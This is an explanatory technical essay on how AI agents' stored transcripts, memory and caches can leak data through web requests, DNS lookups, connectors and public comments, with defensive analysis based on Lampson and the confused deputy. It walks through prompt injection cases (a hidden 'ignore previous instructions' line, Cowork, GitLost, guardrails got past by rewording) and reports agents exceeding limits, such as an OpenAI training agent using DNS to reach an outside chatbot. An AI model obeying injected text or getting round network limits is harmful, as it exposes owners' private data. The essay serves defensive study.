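# How an AI agent with network access can leak its stored history

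## Agents, containers and jobs

In an AI agent, a program runs a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as shell commands and web requests. Operators usually run those commands inside a container, which here means any isolated environment with its own files and network rules, including a virtual machine. Agents leave behind records such as transcripts of earlier jobs, memory files and caches. If a later job can read those records and reach the network, it can leak data from earlier jobs, even if each job looked safe to the person who approved it.

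Suppose a company gives an agent two jobs. On Monday it asks the agent to find duplicate entries in a file of customer records, and it switches off the container's network because the records are private. The agent prints some rows, compares them and reports the duplicates. On Tuesday the company asks the agent to read a software library's public documentation page and list what changed in the latest version. That job needs the network, so the company switches it on. The new request contains nothing private, but the company has kept Monday's container to avoid reinstalling everything, and Monday's transcript, including the printed customer records, is still on its disk.

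Anything in that transcript could leak on Tuesday. Even if the company removed the customer file on Monday night, the transcript still contains the rows that the agent printed, including names and phone numbers. It also contains anything else that appeared in the output of the agent's commands, such as a database password in an error message. A leak is not certain, because the agent may read the documentation and write its list without ever opening the transcript. But the data had no way out on Monday, and the person who approved Tuesday's job had no reason to think about customer records.

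The problem is older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run an untrusted program so that it cannot pass its input to anyone but its caller. Blocking unauthorized access is not enough, because the program has to read the data it works on. Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with memory, since a program that keeps data between calls can collect it during one call and hand it over when its owner calls later. A confined program must therefore be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. Lampson thought this was easy to enforce in most systems of the time. Agents are deliberately built to break this rule, because people want them to pick up where they left off. In *How we contain Claude across products*, engineers at the AI company Anthropic describe how they restrict their own agents and note that a growing share of an agent's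 context persists across sessions.

Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had shown how a web page could extract a user's name, home city and employer from a Claude chat with memories of past conversations. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

### The parts of an agent

The model takes in and produces text, but it cannot run anything itself. The program around it, which developers call the harness, sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and controls what text the model receives next. In Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

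Tools are the actions the harness offers to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the tools in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: a shell tool that runs commands, a planning tool, web search, and any tools the user has added through MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to outside services through a common protocol.

Commands run in the container, but some tools may run outside it. Codex's sandbox, or restricted environment, covers only Codex's own shell tool, so MCP servers must enforce their own limits. The harness may also run outside the container. Anthropic first ran the whole loop of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, inside a virtual machine. It later moved the loop out and left only code execution inside, because any failure during the machine's startup had made Cowork unusable.

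The model often runs in yet another place, on its developer's servers. On Monday, "network off" therefore means only that commands in the container cannot connect to anything. The harness still sends the model every prompt, including the customer rows, and the company has to accept this before the job starts.

A job is one assigned piece of work, with its own inputs, permissions and expected output. A session is one continuous run of the agent. Jobs and sessions often don't correspond one to one. A job may take several sessions, because a person can save a session and resume it the next day. A session may also contain more than one job, because a person may type a new request into the previous day's session. The company's data rules apply to jobs, but the software keeps its records by session.

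### One command and its record

For the first command of Monday's job, the harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, such as one that prints the first twenty lines of the customer file. The command is only text at first. If the harness's permission settings allow it, the harness runs it in the container and collects the output. As Bolin describes, the harness then appends that output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then picks its next command with those twenty lines of customer data in its input.

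The loop continues until the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, as it stood on 21 September 2026, gives an example with failing software tests. In the first round, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. The model calls tools to read two files in the second round, then to make an edit and rerun the tests in the third. Its fourth reply is plain text reporting that all three tests pass. The prompt grows each round. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, so a row printed early on Monday is included in every later request until the session ends or the harness replaces the older text with a summary.

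The harness also saves the output to disk. As of 23 November 2026, Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in a folder under the user's home directory, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The user can use this file to rewind a session, resume it or branch off a copy. A new session starts without the earlier conversation, so unless something from Monday went into a memory file, the model begins Tuesday with no customers in its prompt. But Monday's transcript is still on disk. If a command on Tuesday searches the home directory for a word in that transcript, the harness returns the matching lines to the model like any other output and copies them into Tuesday's transcript.

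Other designs keep the record outside the container where commands run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, published in April 2026, describes a hosted service whose first version kept the session log, the harness and the environment for commands in a single container. A container failure destroyed the session, and code that the model wrote ran alongside login credentials. The engineers then moved the harness and the log out. The harness can now fetch every event from the log, including text that is no longer in the model's prompt, and the container holds no transcript for a command to open unless something copies one in. Anthropic says that on claude.ai, its chat product, the container's files last for a single session. Under that design, the files in the earlier example would not last past Monday night, but the agent would have no lasting workspace.

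### What a container checks

A container determines which files a command can open and which addresses it can reach. In the version of Claude Code's sandbox that Anthropic describes, commands can read files but can write only inside the workspace, and they have no network access by default.

By Tuesday, the company has opened the network. A command opens Monday's transcript, which the file rules allow, and a command connects to a website, which the network rules allow. Between the two checks, the customer row is ordinary text in a program's memory or in the model's prompt, with no label recording where it came from. The company's rule might be that customer records can go only to the billing system, but enforcing it would require checking the data and its destination together, which neither check does. The container can therefore work as designed and still let the row reach a stranger.

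An outside report showed Anthropic that Claude Cowork could leak files through an address its network rules allowed. Those rules used an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, which had to include Anthropic's own API address because the product cannot work without the model. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account through the permitted address. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic's engineers wrote. They now think of an allowlist entry as granting every function the address offers, including uploads to other people's accounts.

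GitHub's *Under the hood*, from March 2026, addresses a similar risk from agents that run in the company's automation service. An agent with shell access that receives a malicious prompt can search configuration files and workflow logs for secrets, then upload them or post them in a public issue or comment, where its job may require it to write. GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container and keeps the firewall and the components that hold login tokens in separate containers.

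### Exfiltration and prompt injection

Security engineers call such a transfer exfiltration. The Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) defines it as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", wording taken from a US government standard, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. For agents, the difficult word is "unauthorized", which refers to the data owner's rules. Those rules may allow an agent to send a customer row to the billing system but not to a web forum. The NIST standard applies its control against exfiltration to both intentional and unintentional cases. Exfiltration can therefore happen without an attacker, for example if Tuesday's agent runs into a bug and posts a public question that includes some of Monday's output as an illustration.

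Attackers usually use prompt injection, which is text that reaches the model as data, or as a prompt that someone pastes in, and makes it follow the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives a harmless example. He imagines a recruiter who asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements for a post. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

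Databases once had the same weakness, which programmers know how to remove by passing each value to the database in a form that it can never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix, though developers can make the attack harder.

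The text can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt instructed Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. On a prompt injection benchmark, by contrast, the company reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a model it has since replaced, succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. The size of the gap means little, because one figure comes from a single prompt run repeatedly and the other from a whole test suite. The rate was higher in the exercise because the model's defenses are meant to catch text that departs from what the user wants, and there the user had supplied the text.

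### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the underlying weakness through an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. One user, who had no authority over those records, named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

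A confused deputy is a program that, like the compiler, has legitimate authority and is induced by someone without that authority to use it on their behalf. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the extra permission. Similarly, Tuesday's job of reading a public page was safe in an empty container and became unsafe once Monday's transcript was there, although nobody had changed the job.

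The company has authorized Tuesday's agent to read the container's files and use the network. The web page's author has no authority over the container, but if the page contains an injected instruction to find old transcripts and send them on, the agent can do both with its existing permissions. Every check passes because the request comes from the agent.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a token for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having that token. David C doubts that the problem can be solved as cleanly for agents. The compiler took one file name from the user, in a known place, whereas a model takes in whole pages, and any sentence in them may act as an instruction. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises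 designing for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call. David C also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Whoever wrote a documentation page has no right to read Monday's transcript, so under that rule the agent would have no right to read it either while processing the page.

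## What an agent's stored history contains

An agent's stored history is everything that earlier sessions left behind and a later session can read. For example, it includes the transcript of Monday's session, which a command on Tuesday can open. A documentation page that Tuesday's session fetches is not part of the history, because no earlier session left it, and neither is a record that no later session can open.

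A file can contain customer data whatever its purpose. If the company deletes Monday's transcript but forgets a folder of pasted text, the folder may still contain the customer rows.

### Context, training data and outside logs

The model's context is the text that the harness sends it with a request, and it may not include the stored history. On Tuesday morning the customer rows are on disk but not in the context, so someone who checked only the model's prompt would not see them.

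Training data is the text a developer uses to build a model, and an agent cannot open it as a file by running a command. A transcript becomes training data only if someone collects it for that purpose. *TrajLong* (2026) describes training material made, with the users' authorization, from transcripts of real software and office tasks. The researchers screened the transcripts for passwords, private keys and similar material, and discarded those that involved internal documents.

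The model's provider may also keep copies. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps Claude Code data on its servers for 30 days under standard commercial terms, and for five years for consumers who allow training. The transcripts on the user's disk have a separate default retention period, also 30 days. Commands in the container can open only the copies on disk, so only those count as stored history.

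Audit logs are often stored outside the agent's container. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that logs it. That log may record earlier requests in detail, but later commands cannot read it unless someone gives the agent access.

GitHub's hosted coding agents are a less clear case. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) explains that each session starts in a fresh container and GitHub stores the log elsewhere. For public repositories, GitHub also publishes the logs on the web, including prompts, commands and their results. The researchers collected logs from 40,565 repositories without needing the developers' consent. A later agent with web access could read these logs, so they meet the definition of stored history, but any secret in them is already public.

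### What Claude Code keeps

Anthropic's documentation describes most of the files that Claude Code leaves behind. The table below combines the online page as of 23 November 2026 with a fuller list from the July version of the Japanese documentation.

| Kind | Who or what writes it | How a later session reads it | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The harness | By resuming the session or opening the file | After 30 days by default |
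| Prompt history, with every prompt the user typed | The harness | By opening the file | When someone deletes it |
| Memory notes | The model | The harness loads an index, and the model opens other notes when it needs them | When the user or the model deletes them |
| Workspace | The user and the agent | By opening the files | When the user or the agent deletes them |
| Scratch files | The agent | By opening the files | With the session's transcript, or when the operating system clears its temporary folder |
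| Cached pastes, images and old versions of edited files | The harness | By opening the files or undoing an edit | After 30 days by default |
| Saved login | The harness | The harness uses it to sign in, and a command may be able to open the file | When someone deletes it |

Claude Code does not encrypt transcripts or prompt history. Only the operating system's file permissions protect them, so any program that runs under the user's account can normally read them. That includes a command in a later session on a different project, unless the sandbox blocks access to the folder that stores them.

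Transcripts usually contain the most, because they record whatever passes through a tool. In October 2025, Willison (2025) had 379 MB of Claude Code transcripts on one computer. He disliked their deletion after 30 days and published a setting that postpones it by 274 years. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) measured 72.6 MB for one developer's 45 sessions with GitHub's Copilot agent over about five months.

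Some transcripts last longer than 30 days even if nobody changes the setting. As of July, the clean-up ran when Claude Code started, so old files would stay on a machine where nobody started it. As of November, Claude Code also pauses the clean-up when it cannot safely determine the retention period, for example because it cannot read a settings file. By default, it keeps transcripts regardless of age if the user started or last continued the session in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork. A user can also save a heap snapshot, a copy of the running program's memory, to investigate a fault. The snapshot contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held, and the clean-up never removes it.

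Memory notes are much shorter, and the model selects what goes into them. As of September 2026, Anthropic describes four kinds, which cover the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, decisions and deadlines in the project, and where to find information elsewhere. The feature is on by default, and all work in one repository on the same machine shares the notes. At the start of every conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first. If the agent wrote a customer's name in that part of the index on Monday, the name would be in the model's prompt on Tuesday before the agent ran any commands. The clean-up skips memory files, so the note could also outlast the transcript it came from.

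The workspace is the project folder. Claude Code also gives many sessions a scratch folder for intermediate results and helper scripts, where the model can read and write without asking permission. On Monday the agent might have saved a sorted copy of the customer file there, and that copy would remain after the company removed the original.

Agents go back to old files. Khan and K S found 292 cases in which one session read a file that a different session had last written. The median gap was 8.8 days, so a risk assessment that covers only the previous day's work would miss most of this reuse.

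Saved logins carry a different risk, because they can let a later session fetch data that no earlier session opened. Keeping a login also tends to preserve other history. According to Anthropic's instructions as of November 2026, rebuilding a development container normally discards its home folder, including the login and session history. A user can avoid signing in again by attaching a storage volume that survives the rebuild, but the volume holds the whole Claude Code folder, so it also keeps the transcripts. One volume may serve all of the user's repositories. As of February 2026, Docker's *Configure Claude Code* described a default in which every later Claude sandbox reuses the API key stored in one volume, even after the user deletes the first sandbox.

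### How a printed password becomes a stored copy

Suppose an agent cannot connect to a database and prints a configuration file to find out why. The file contains the database password. The harness saves the output, so the password is now in two files, the original and the transcript. If the model then tests the connection with a command that includes the password, the harness saves that too, and the transcript contains a second copy. The model may add a third by mentioning the password in its reply.

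Deleting the configuration file leaves every copy of the password in the transcript. The company can make those copies useless by changing the password at the database, but first somebody has to notice that the agent printed it.

An agent can also print a secret without opening any file that holds one. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) give the example of a debugging command that lists running programs. One program's command line included a cloud service key, so the key appeared in the list and went into the transcript. The key was inside a longer shell expression, where a scanner that looks for a simple name and value could miss it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that existing detectors look for secrets written into source code and do not cover credentials that a program prints and a model then reads.

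### Secrets in real transcripts

There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes a lack of benchmarks that measure leakage under realistic development conditions.

Khan and K S made the most direct count by searching their 45 sessions for common token formats, private keys and password assignments. They found matches in 16 sessions (36%) and in 1,326 of 102,233 records (1.3%). Only 44 of the matches were in prompts that a person had typed, while 654 were in the agent's messages and 628 were in the inputs to its tools, such as commands.

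Those figures fit the copying described above. The researchers considered 208 of the matches high-confidence tokens, and these were copies of only five distinct tokens, about 40 of each. The three categories account for every match, so the count includes no secrets in tool output, where a printed password first appears. A similar search of transcripts that save tool output, as Claude Code's do, might find more. But all the sessions came from one developer, and many of the remaining matches may not be real credentials.

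*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports a much lower rate from a larger collection. Of 230,935 sessions, 1,059 (0.46%) contained a credential that the user had pasted into the prompt. This rate is compatible with the higher figure because it excludes what the agent wrote. The same exclusion would have removed 97% of the matches in the Copilot count. Secrets were also spread unevenly across the larger collection, with one GitHub token appearing 1,023 times in three sessions by the same user.

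A simple pattern search for credentials can greatly overcount them. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched conversations in which people had asked a chatbot for code, and the first search flagged 1,380. After removing placeholders such as "insert your key here" and inspecting the rest by hand, the researchers found real secrets in 111, about 8% of those flagged. These were chats rather than agent sessions, so the 8% figure can't be applied to agent transcripts.

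The 36% figure is therefore not an estimate of the rate for agent users in general. It is still reasonable to assume that a few months of one person's transcripts contain a working credential, because only a careful search could show that they don't.

### GitHub's cache and repository memory

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents as automated jobs on a repository, for example to review proposed changes or write a daily report. A workflow's author can give the agent a memory folder. The agent reads and writes ordinary files there, and GitHub saves them for the next run. Unlike a transcript, the folder contains only what the agent chose to put there.

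As of November 2026, GitHub's *MemoryOps* lists three places to keep these files. Cache memory keeps them in the temporary storage of GitHub's automation service, repository memory in a branch of the repository, and comment memory in a comment on an issue or proposed change.

According to GitHub's *Cache Memory*, each saved copy of cache memory lasts seven days by default, workflow authors can keep copies for up to 90 days, and each repository has a limit of 10 GB. Each run starts from the previous run's files and saves a new copy when it finishes. In a workflow that runs every day, a customer's name could therefore remain in memory for months unless the agent removed it.

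A cache normally serves one workflow across all branches of the repository, but the workflow's author can share it with the repository's other workflows. GitHub offers a setting that stops runs handling trusted content from reading what less trusted runs wrote. This protects memory from tampering but does little for confidentiality, because the least trusted runs can still read everything.

Repository memory does not expire. GitHub's *Repo Memory* describes how GitHub commits the agent's changes to a separate branch after each run. The default limits of 100 KB per file and 10 KB of changes per run leave ample room for a password. Anyone who can read the repository can read the branch. If the repository is public, a secret in the agent's memory therefore becomes public as soon as GitHub saves it, even if no later job leaks it.

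GitHub advises storing only aggregate statistics and anonymized data, and never credentials or personal information. It gives a file with the number of open issues as a good example and a file with a user's name and email address as a bad one. The page on repository memory is slightly less strict, since it also recommends private repositories for sensitive data.

Authors may find this advice hard to apply, because the agent usually decides what to write. GitHub suggests that a general prompt is enough and that the agent can work out the file structure on its first run. An author can restrict file types and sizes, but a permitted text file can still contain an email address. To follow the advice, the author would have to tell the agent what to leave out and then check the files.

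### Hard cases

A repository's commit history contains earlier versions of its files. If Monday's agent commits a file with a password and removes the password in a second commit, the first commit still contains it. That version is stored history if Tuesday's agent can reach it. GitHub's repository memory, for example, copies only the latest commit into the container, so the agent can't read earlier versions unless it can download them. A password that a developer committed years before anyone used an agent is not stored history, because no agent session left it there. Tuesday's agent could still read it just as easily, and the company has to protect it too.

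Some developers commit transcripts to their repositories. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports 14,789 sessions in 1,441 public repositories, in the folder where the tool SpecStory exports chat histories. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had opted in to Entire, a tool that saves transcripts on a separate branch. Anyone who makes a full copy of such a repository also gets the transcripts. Claude Code's 30-day clean-up deletes the original on the developer's computer but not these copies.

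A package cache holds software libraries that earlier jobs downloaded, so that later jobs don't have to download them again. If several jobs share the cache, its files count as stored history for each of them, whichever job downloaded them and whether or not they are sensitive. If the company filled the cache while preparing the container, before any agent ran, the files are part of the starting environment instead. Most of the files are harmless because they are public libraries that anyone can download. But the cache may also contain the company's private code, and even a list of package names can reveal what another team is building.

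The hardest case is a secret that someone has removed from a summary but that a reader can still infer. Suppose an agent writes in a memory note that the production password is the test password with the year changed, and a workspace file contains the test password. A search for the production password would find nothing, but an agent that reads both files can work it out. The production password should count as part of stored history because an agent can recover it in a later session from what earlier sessions left.

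Xia and Park tested a simpler version of this problem. They planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions and replaced the ones they detected with labels. A reader could still reconstruct 23.5% of them, because some were split up or embedded in other text. Their full system, which also tracks related mentions across a session, reduced that figure to zero on the same data. It is not designed to catch paraphrases or chains of reasoning, so it could miss a clue like the one in the password note.

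## The ways data can leave a container

A channel is any route by which data can leave a job. Network connections are the obvious examples, but an agent whose container has no network access may still be able to run a web search, post a comment or save a file that another job will open. There are three kinds of channel:

- The container connects to another computer itself, for example when a command downloads a page.
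- Another system acts for the agent, such as a hosted search service, a connector to the company's email or the model provider.
- The agent leaves output where others can read it, such as a comment on a public website or a file in a shared folder.

Each kind needs different controls. A firewall around the container can block a download, but not a search that a provider runs on its own servers, and it doesn't control who can read a comment.

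### Fetching a page also sends data

Reading a public documentation page, as in Tuesday's job, can also send data out. To fetch a page, a command has to send the server an address, and the agent can put almost any text in that address. When a person searches a website, for example, the search words often travel as part of the address. If the agent searched the documentation site for an error message from Monday's transcript, and the message included a customer's name, the site would receive the name. Its owner could find it in the server's logs even if the search returned nothing.

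An agent with read-only web access can still leak data, because its requests can carry text. An allowlist reduces the number of possible recipients, but the agent can still send text to a permitted site.

Requests for images can carry data too. Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025) describes an attack in which hidden instructions made GitHub's Copilot assistant search a victim's private repositories for data such as API keys and source code. GitHub's security policy normally stops its web pages from sending data directly to outside sites. But GitHub runs a proxy that fetches outside images for its users, and the attack sent the data out in image requests that this proxy relayed.

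Looking up a domain name also sends information out. Computers on the internet find each other by numerical address, so a command that connects to a named site first has to look up the name in the domain name system (DNS). The container sends the name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver has no saved answer, it passes the name on, eventually to a name server that the domain's owner controls. The name, like a web address, can contain text, and the owner gets that text during the lookup, even if a firewall then blocks the connection.

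Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, trained a small open model to leak a secret and ran it in a container whose gateway dropped all traffic except DNS lookups. They recovered the secret from the log of lookups alone. They argue that even strict network rules tend to allow lookups because little software works without them.

They also cite three recent cases involving commercial systems. In one, researchers got data out of ChatGPT's environment for running code, although its documentation ruled out outbound requests. In another, researchers used lookups to escape an Amazon code-running service that Amazon had advertised as having no external network access. In the third, which involved no attacker, an OpenAI research agent in training found that lookups still worked and used them to consult an outside chatbot. The vendors in the first two cases have since deployed fixes,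 but a company that reads "no internet access" in a product description should still check whether the product blocks lookups too.

### Actions that other systems take

An agent can send data out without any connection from its container. When the model uses a hosted search tool, the harness passes the query to a service, which runs the search on its own machines. If Monday's agent had such a tool, it could have searched the web for one of the duplicate customers by name while the container's network was off, and the search would not appear in the container's network logs.

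A connector lets the agent read from another service or act in it, usually with a login supplied by the operator. It may run on the same machine as the agent or on a remote one. As of May 2026, GitHub offered a connector for reading repositories that ran by default on the agent's virtual machine, though in another mode GitHub hosted it. The model might issue the same tool call in both cases, so an operator would have to check the configuration to know where the text went.

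Even a read-only connector receives data, because a call to it includes details such as a search term. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a scan for secrets in both read and write calls to its MCP server that involve public repositories. It described tool calls as the primary way MCP leaks secrets when used with these repositories.

The call to the model provider is the hardest channel to close, because the agent can't work without it. The company has already accepted that the provider will receive Monday's customer rows, but only under the company's own account. In the Claude Cowork case described earlier, the files went to an attacker's account at the same address.

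Programs other than the harness may also be able to use this channel. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a separate proxy can make the model calls and hold the login for them. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, as of May 2026, operators should not rely on that proxy to authenticate code already running in the agent's container. A script the agent downloaded might therefore be able to send text to the provider through the proxy.

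### Outputs that others can read

Most jobs are meant to produce something for other people to read, and the risk depends on who reads it. A final reply may go to one employee, while a comment on a public repository is visible to everyone. Even the reply can break the company's rules without data leaving the company, for example if Tuesday's summary quotes a row of customer records and the employee who requested it isn't allowed to see them.

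Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports a large leak that happened without an attacker. Researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations in more than 900 public repositories. Developers had asked agents to prove that user interface fixes worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser, and coding agents work from the command line, so some agents put their screenshots in public repositories instead.

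At one manufacturer, an agent created a public repository in a developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records there. The security team didn't notice because the agent was running on the developer's laptop and the repository was outside the company's GitHub organization. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames.

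These agents also had to connect to GitHub, and blocking it would have stopped the developers' normal work. An allowlist entry for the site would allow access to both the company's private repositories and a public one that the agent had just created.

At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the upload method as a skill, which is a set of instructions that later sessions can load. Within a week they had uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. The stored history now included directions that later agents could follow to send new data through the same channel.

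### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma Security published an attack that leaked data through a public comment. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow, built with GitHub Agentic Workflows, that started when someone assigned an issue (a report or request posted to a repository). The workflow's agent read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in response. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

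The researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. As requested, the agent fetched the README file, a project's introductory page, from one public and one private repository, then posted the contents of both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings. The demonstration used a test repository under Levi's own account and does not show that anyone had attacked a real company this way.

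Less than a month earlier, GitHub (2026) had written that the product's safeguards included read-only permissions by default, a container behind a firewall, and validation of the agent's outputs. Read-only permissions didn't prevent the leak because the attacker wanted the agent to read something, and the firewall didn't prevent it because the agent never had to contact the attacker's server. The agent can't post a comment directly, so it hands the text to a separate job that has permission to post it after a check. Once the text passed that check, GitHub's own system published it.

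In *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Levi similarly describes the comment as a built-in publishing mechanism. The attacker only had to be able to open a public issue, and needed no stolen password or access to anything private.

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* blames the workflow's configuration. GitHub's documentation, in its May 2026 version, gives some support to the second view. By default, the agent's GitHub tools could read only the current repository and public ones, so someone had to add a login token before they could read other private repositories. But once the workflow author added a token, the agent could by default read every repository the token could reach. The configuration made the leak possible, but these defaults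 made it easy for an author who wanted the agent to consult one private repository to grant access to many by mistake.

The pattern was also known. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, had described an attack from May 2025 in which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used a malicious public issue to make an agent reveal private information through GitHub's MCP server. The attack combined access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

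SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma disclosed the problem to GitHub. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not respond to the news site The Register and had not added a warning that Noma proposed for the documentation. Six days after Noma's post, GitHub merged *feat* (2026), a code change that lets authors opt out of protections against data flowing from private to public repositories. The gateway's specification already defined those protections, and the timing alone doesn't show that the change was a response to Noma.

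No earlier agent session had left the README there, so it was not stored history. But if the agent had been able to read a memory file containing a customer's name, the name could have been published in a comment in the same way.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In the confinement problem, a customer wants to keep private data from reaching the owner of the program that processes it. Lampson gave six examples of how the data could leak, besides the program remembering it between calls. The table pairs each of the six with a rough equivalent for agents.

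| Lampson's example | Lampson's category | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to a permanent file in the owner's directory | Storage | Saving a file in a shared folder |
| Letting the owner read a temporary file before its deletion | Storage | Leaving a scratch file where another running job can open it |
| Sending a message to a process the owner controls | Storage | Sending a web request |
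| Encoding data in the bill for the program's use | Legitimate | Encoding data in a comment that the job has to post |
| Opening and closing a file so that another program can detect it | Storage | Doing the same on a disk that two containers share |
| Varying the load on the computer | Covert | Doing the same on a machine that two containers share |

A storage channel is anything that the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. A legitimate channel is one the program needs for its work, such as the bill for its services. A covert channel is one that was never meant to carry information. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

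Forbidding a program from calling any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson considered this impractical and proposed a weaker rule, under which the customer must either trust each program that the confined program calls or confine that program too. By the same rule, a company whose agent calls a hosted search service should treat that service as a recipient of customer records unless something prevents the records from reaching it.

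Lampson proposed that the customer determine everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. This can work for a bill, because the customer can calculate the right amount from published prices. It is much harder for a comment, because the company uses an agent so that nobody has to write the comment in advance.

Agent designs often don't address covert channels. GitHub's threat model excludes attacks that use covert channels or side channels. In a side channel, a program's normal operation reveals data to an observer as a side effect, for example through how long the program takes. One reason to exclude such attacks is that preventing them can hurt performance. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 paper that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels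 would slow the system unreasonably.

The exclusion is sensible for most agents, because an attacker who can get a comment posted doesn't need to signal through the computer's load. But a slow channel can still be enough to leak a password. Lampson estimated that even a bill in a restricted format could carry a few bits or tens of bits. At ten bits per job, a 20-character password stored at the usual eight bits per character would take 16 jobs to send. If the password stays in stored history, all 16 jobs can read it.

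The word "covert" can also be confusing. Haryati and Zychlinski apply it to name lookups, but a lookup exists to send a name, so it isn't covert in Lampson's sense. Many security engineers now also use the term for some storage channels. If a product's threat model excludes covert channels, a company should ask the vendor whether that includes name lookups.

### An offline agent with a shared store

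Suppose an agent runs in a container with no internet access, not even name lookups, and has no hosted tools. The job's only internet connection is the call to the model provider. The agent works on customer records and saves an intermediate file in a folder that other jobs can open. The next job to open the folder may have network access and could send the file on. The folder therefore counts as a channel, because it lets data leave the first job. It also fits Lampson's storage category, however long the file stays there before another job reads it.

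Under this definition, almost every agent that keeps files between jobs has a channel. A narrower definition would miss the step in which the disk of Monday's agent carried customer rows to Tuesday's job. A channel isn't necessarily a problem. The folder breaks no rule if the company allows every job that opens it to see customer records and none of those jobs can pass them to anyone else. A scratch file that is deleted before any other job can open it isn't a channel.

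GitHub's cache memory is a shared store of this kind. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, the cache has separate branches for different levels of trust in a workflow run. The least trusted runs can still read everything. If several workflows share the cache, one that handles private issues could save a customer's name there, and another that answers public issues could later read the name and post it in a comment.

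## What one job can expose compared with its whole history

The company in the Monday and Tuesday example approves each job separately, checking the data that comes with the job and the places the agent can send data. On Tuesday, this check misses the customer rows in the stored history.

### Defining exposure

For any job, let D be the data that comes with it, H the stored history it can read, and C its open channels. The job's exposure, E, is the set of forbidden pairs:

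E = {(x, c) : x is in D or H, c is in C, and the data owner's rules forbid sending x through c}

Someone who reviews the job alone checks only D against C and misses every forbidden pair whose item comes from H. The table below applies the definition to the two jobs, assuming that one employee requested both and that the company lets this employee and its model provider see customer records.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
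|---|---|---|
| D | The customer file | The address of a public page |
| H | Nothing | Monday's transcript, including customer rows |
| C | The model provider and the reply to the employee | The same two, plus the documentation site and name lookups |
| Forbidden pairs from D | None | None |
| Forbidden pairs from H | None | Every customer row paired with the documentation site, and every row paired with name lookups |

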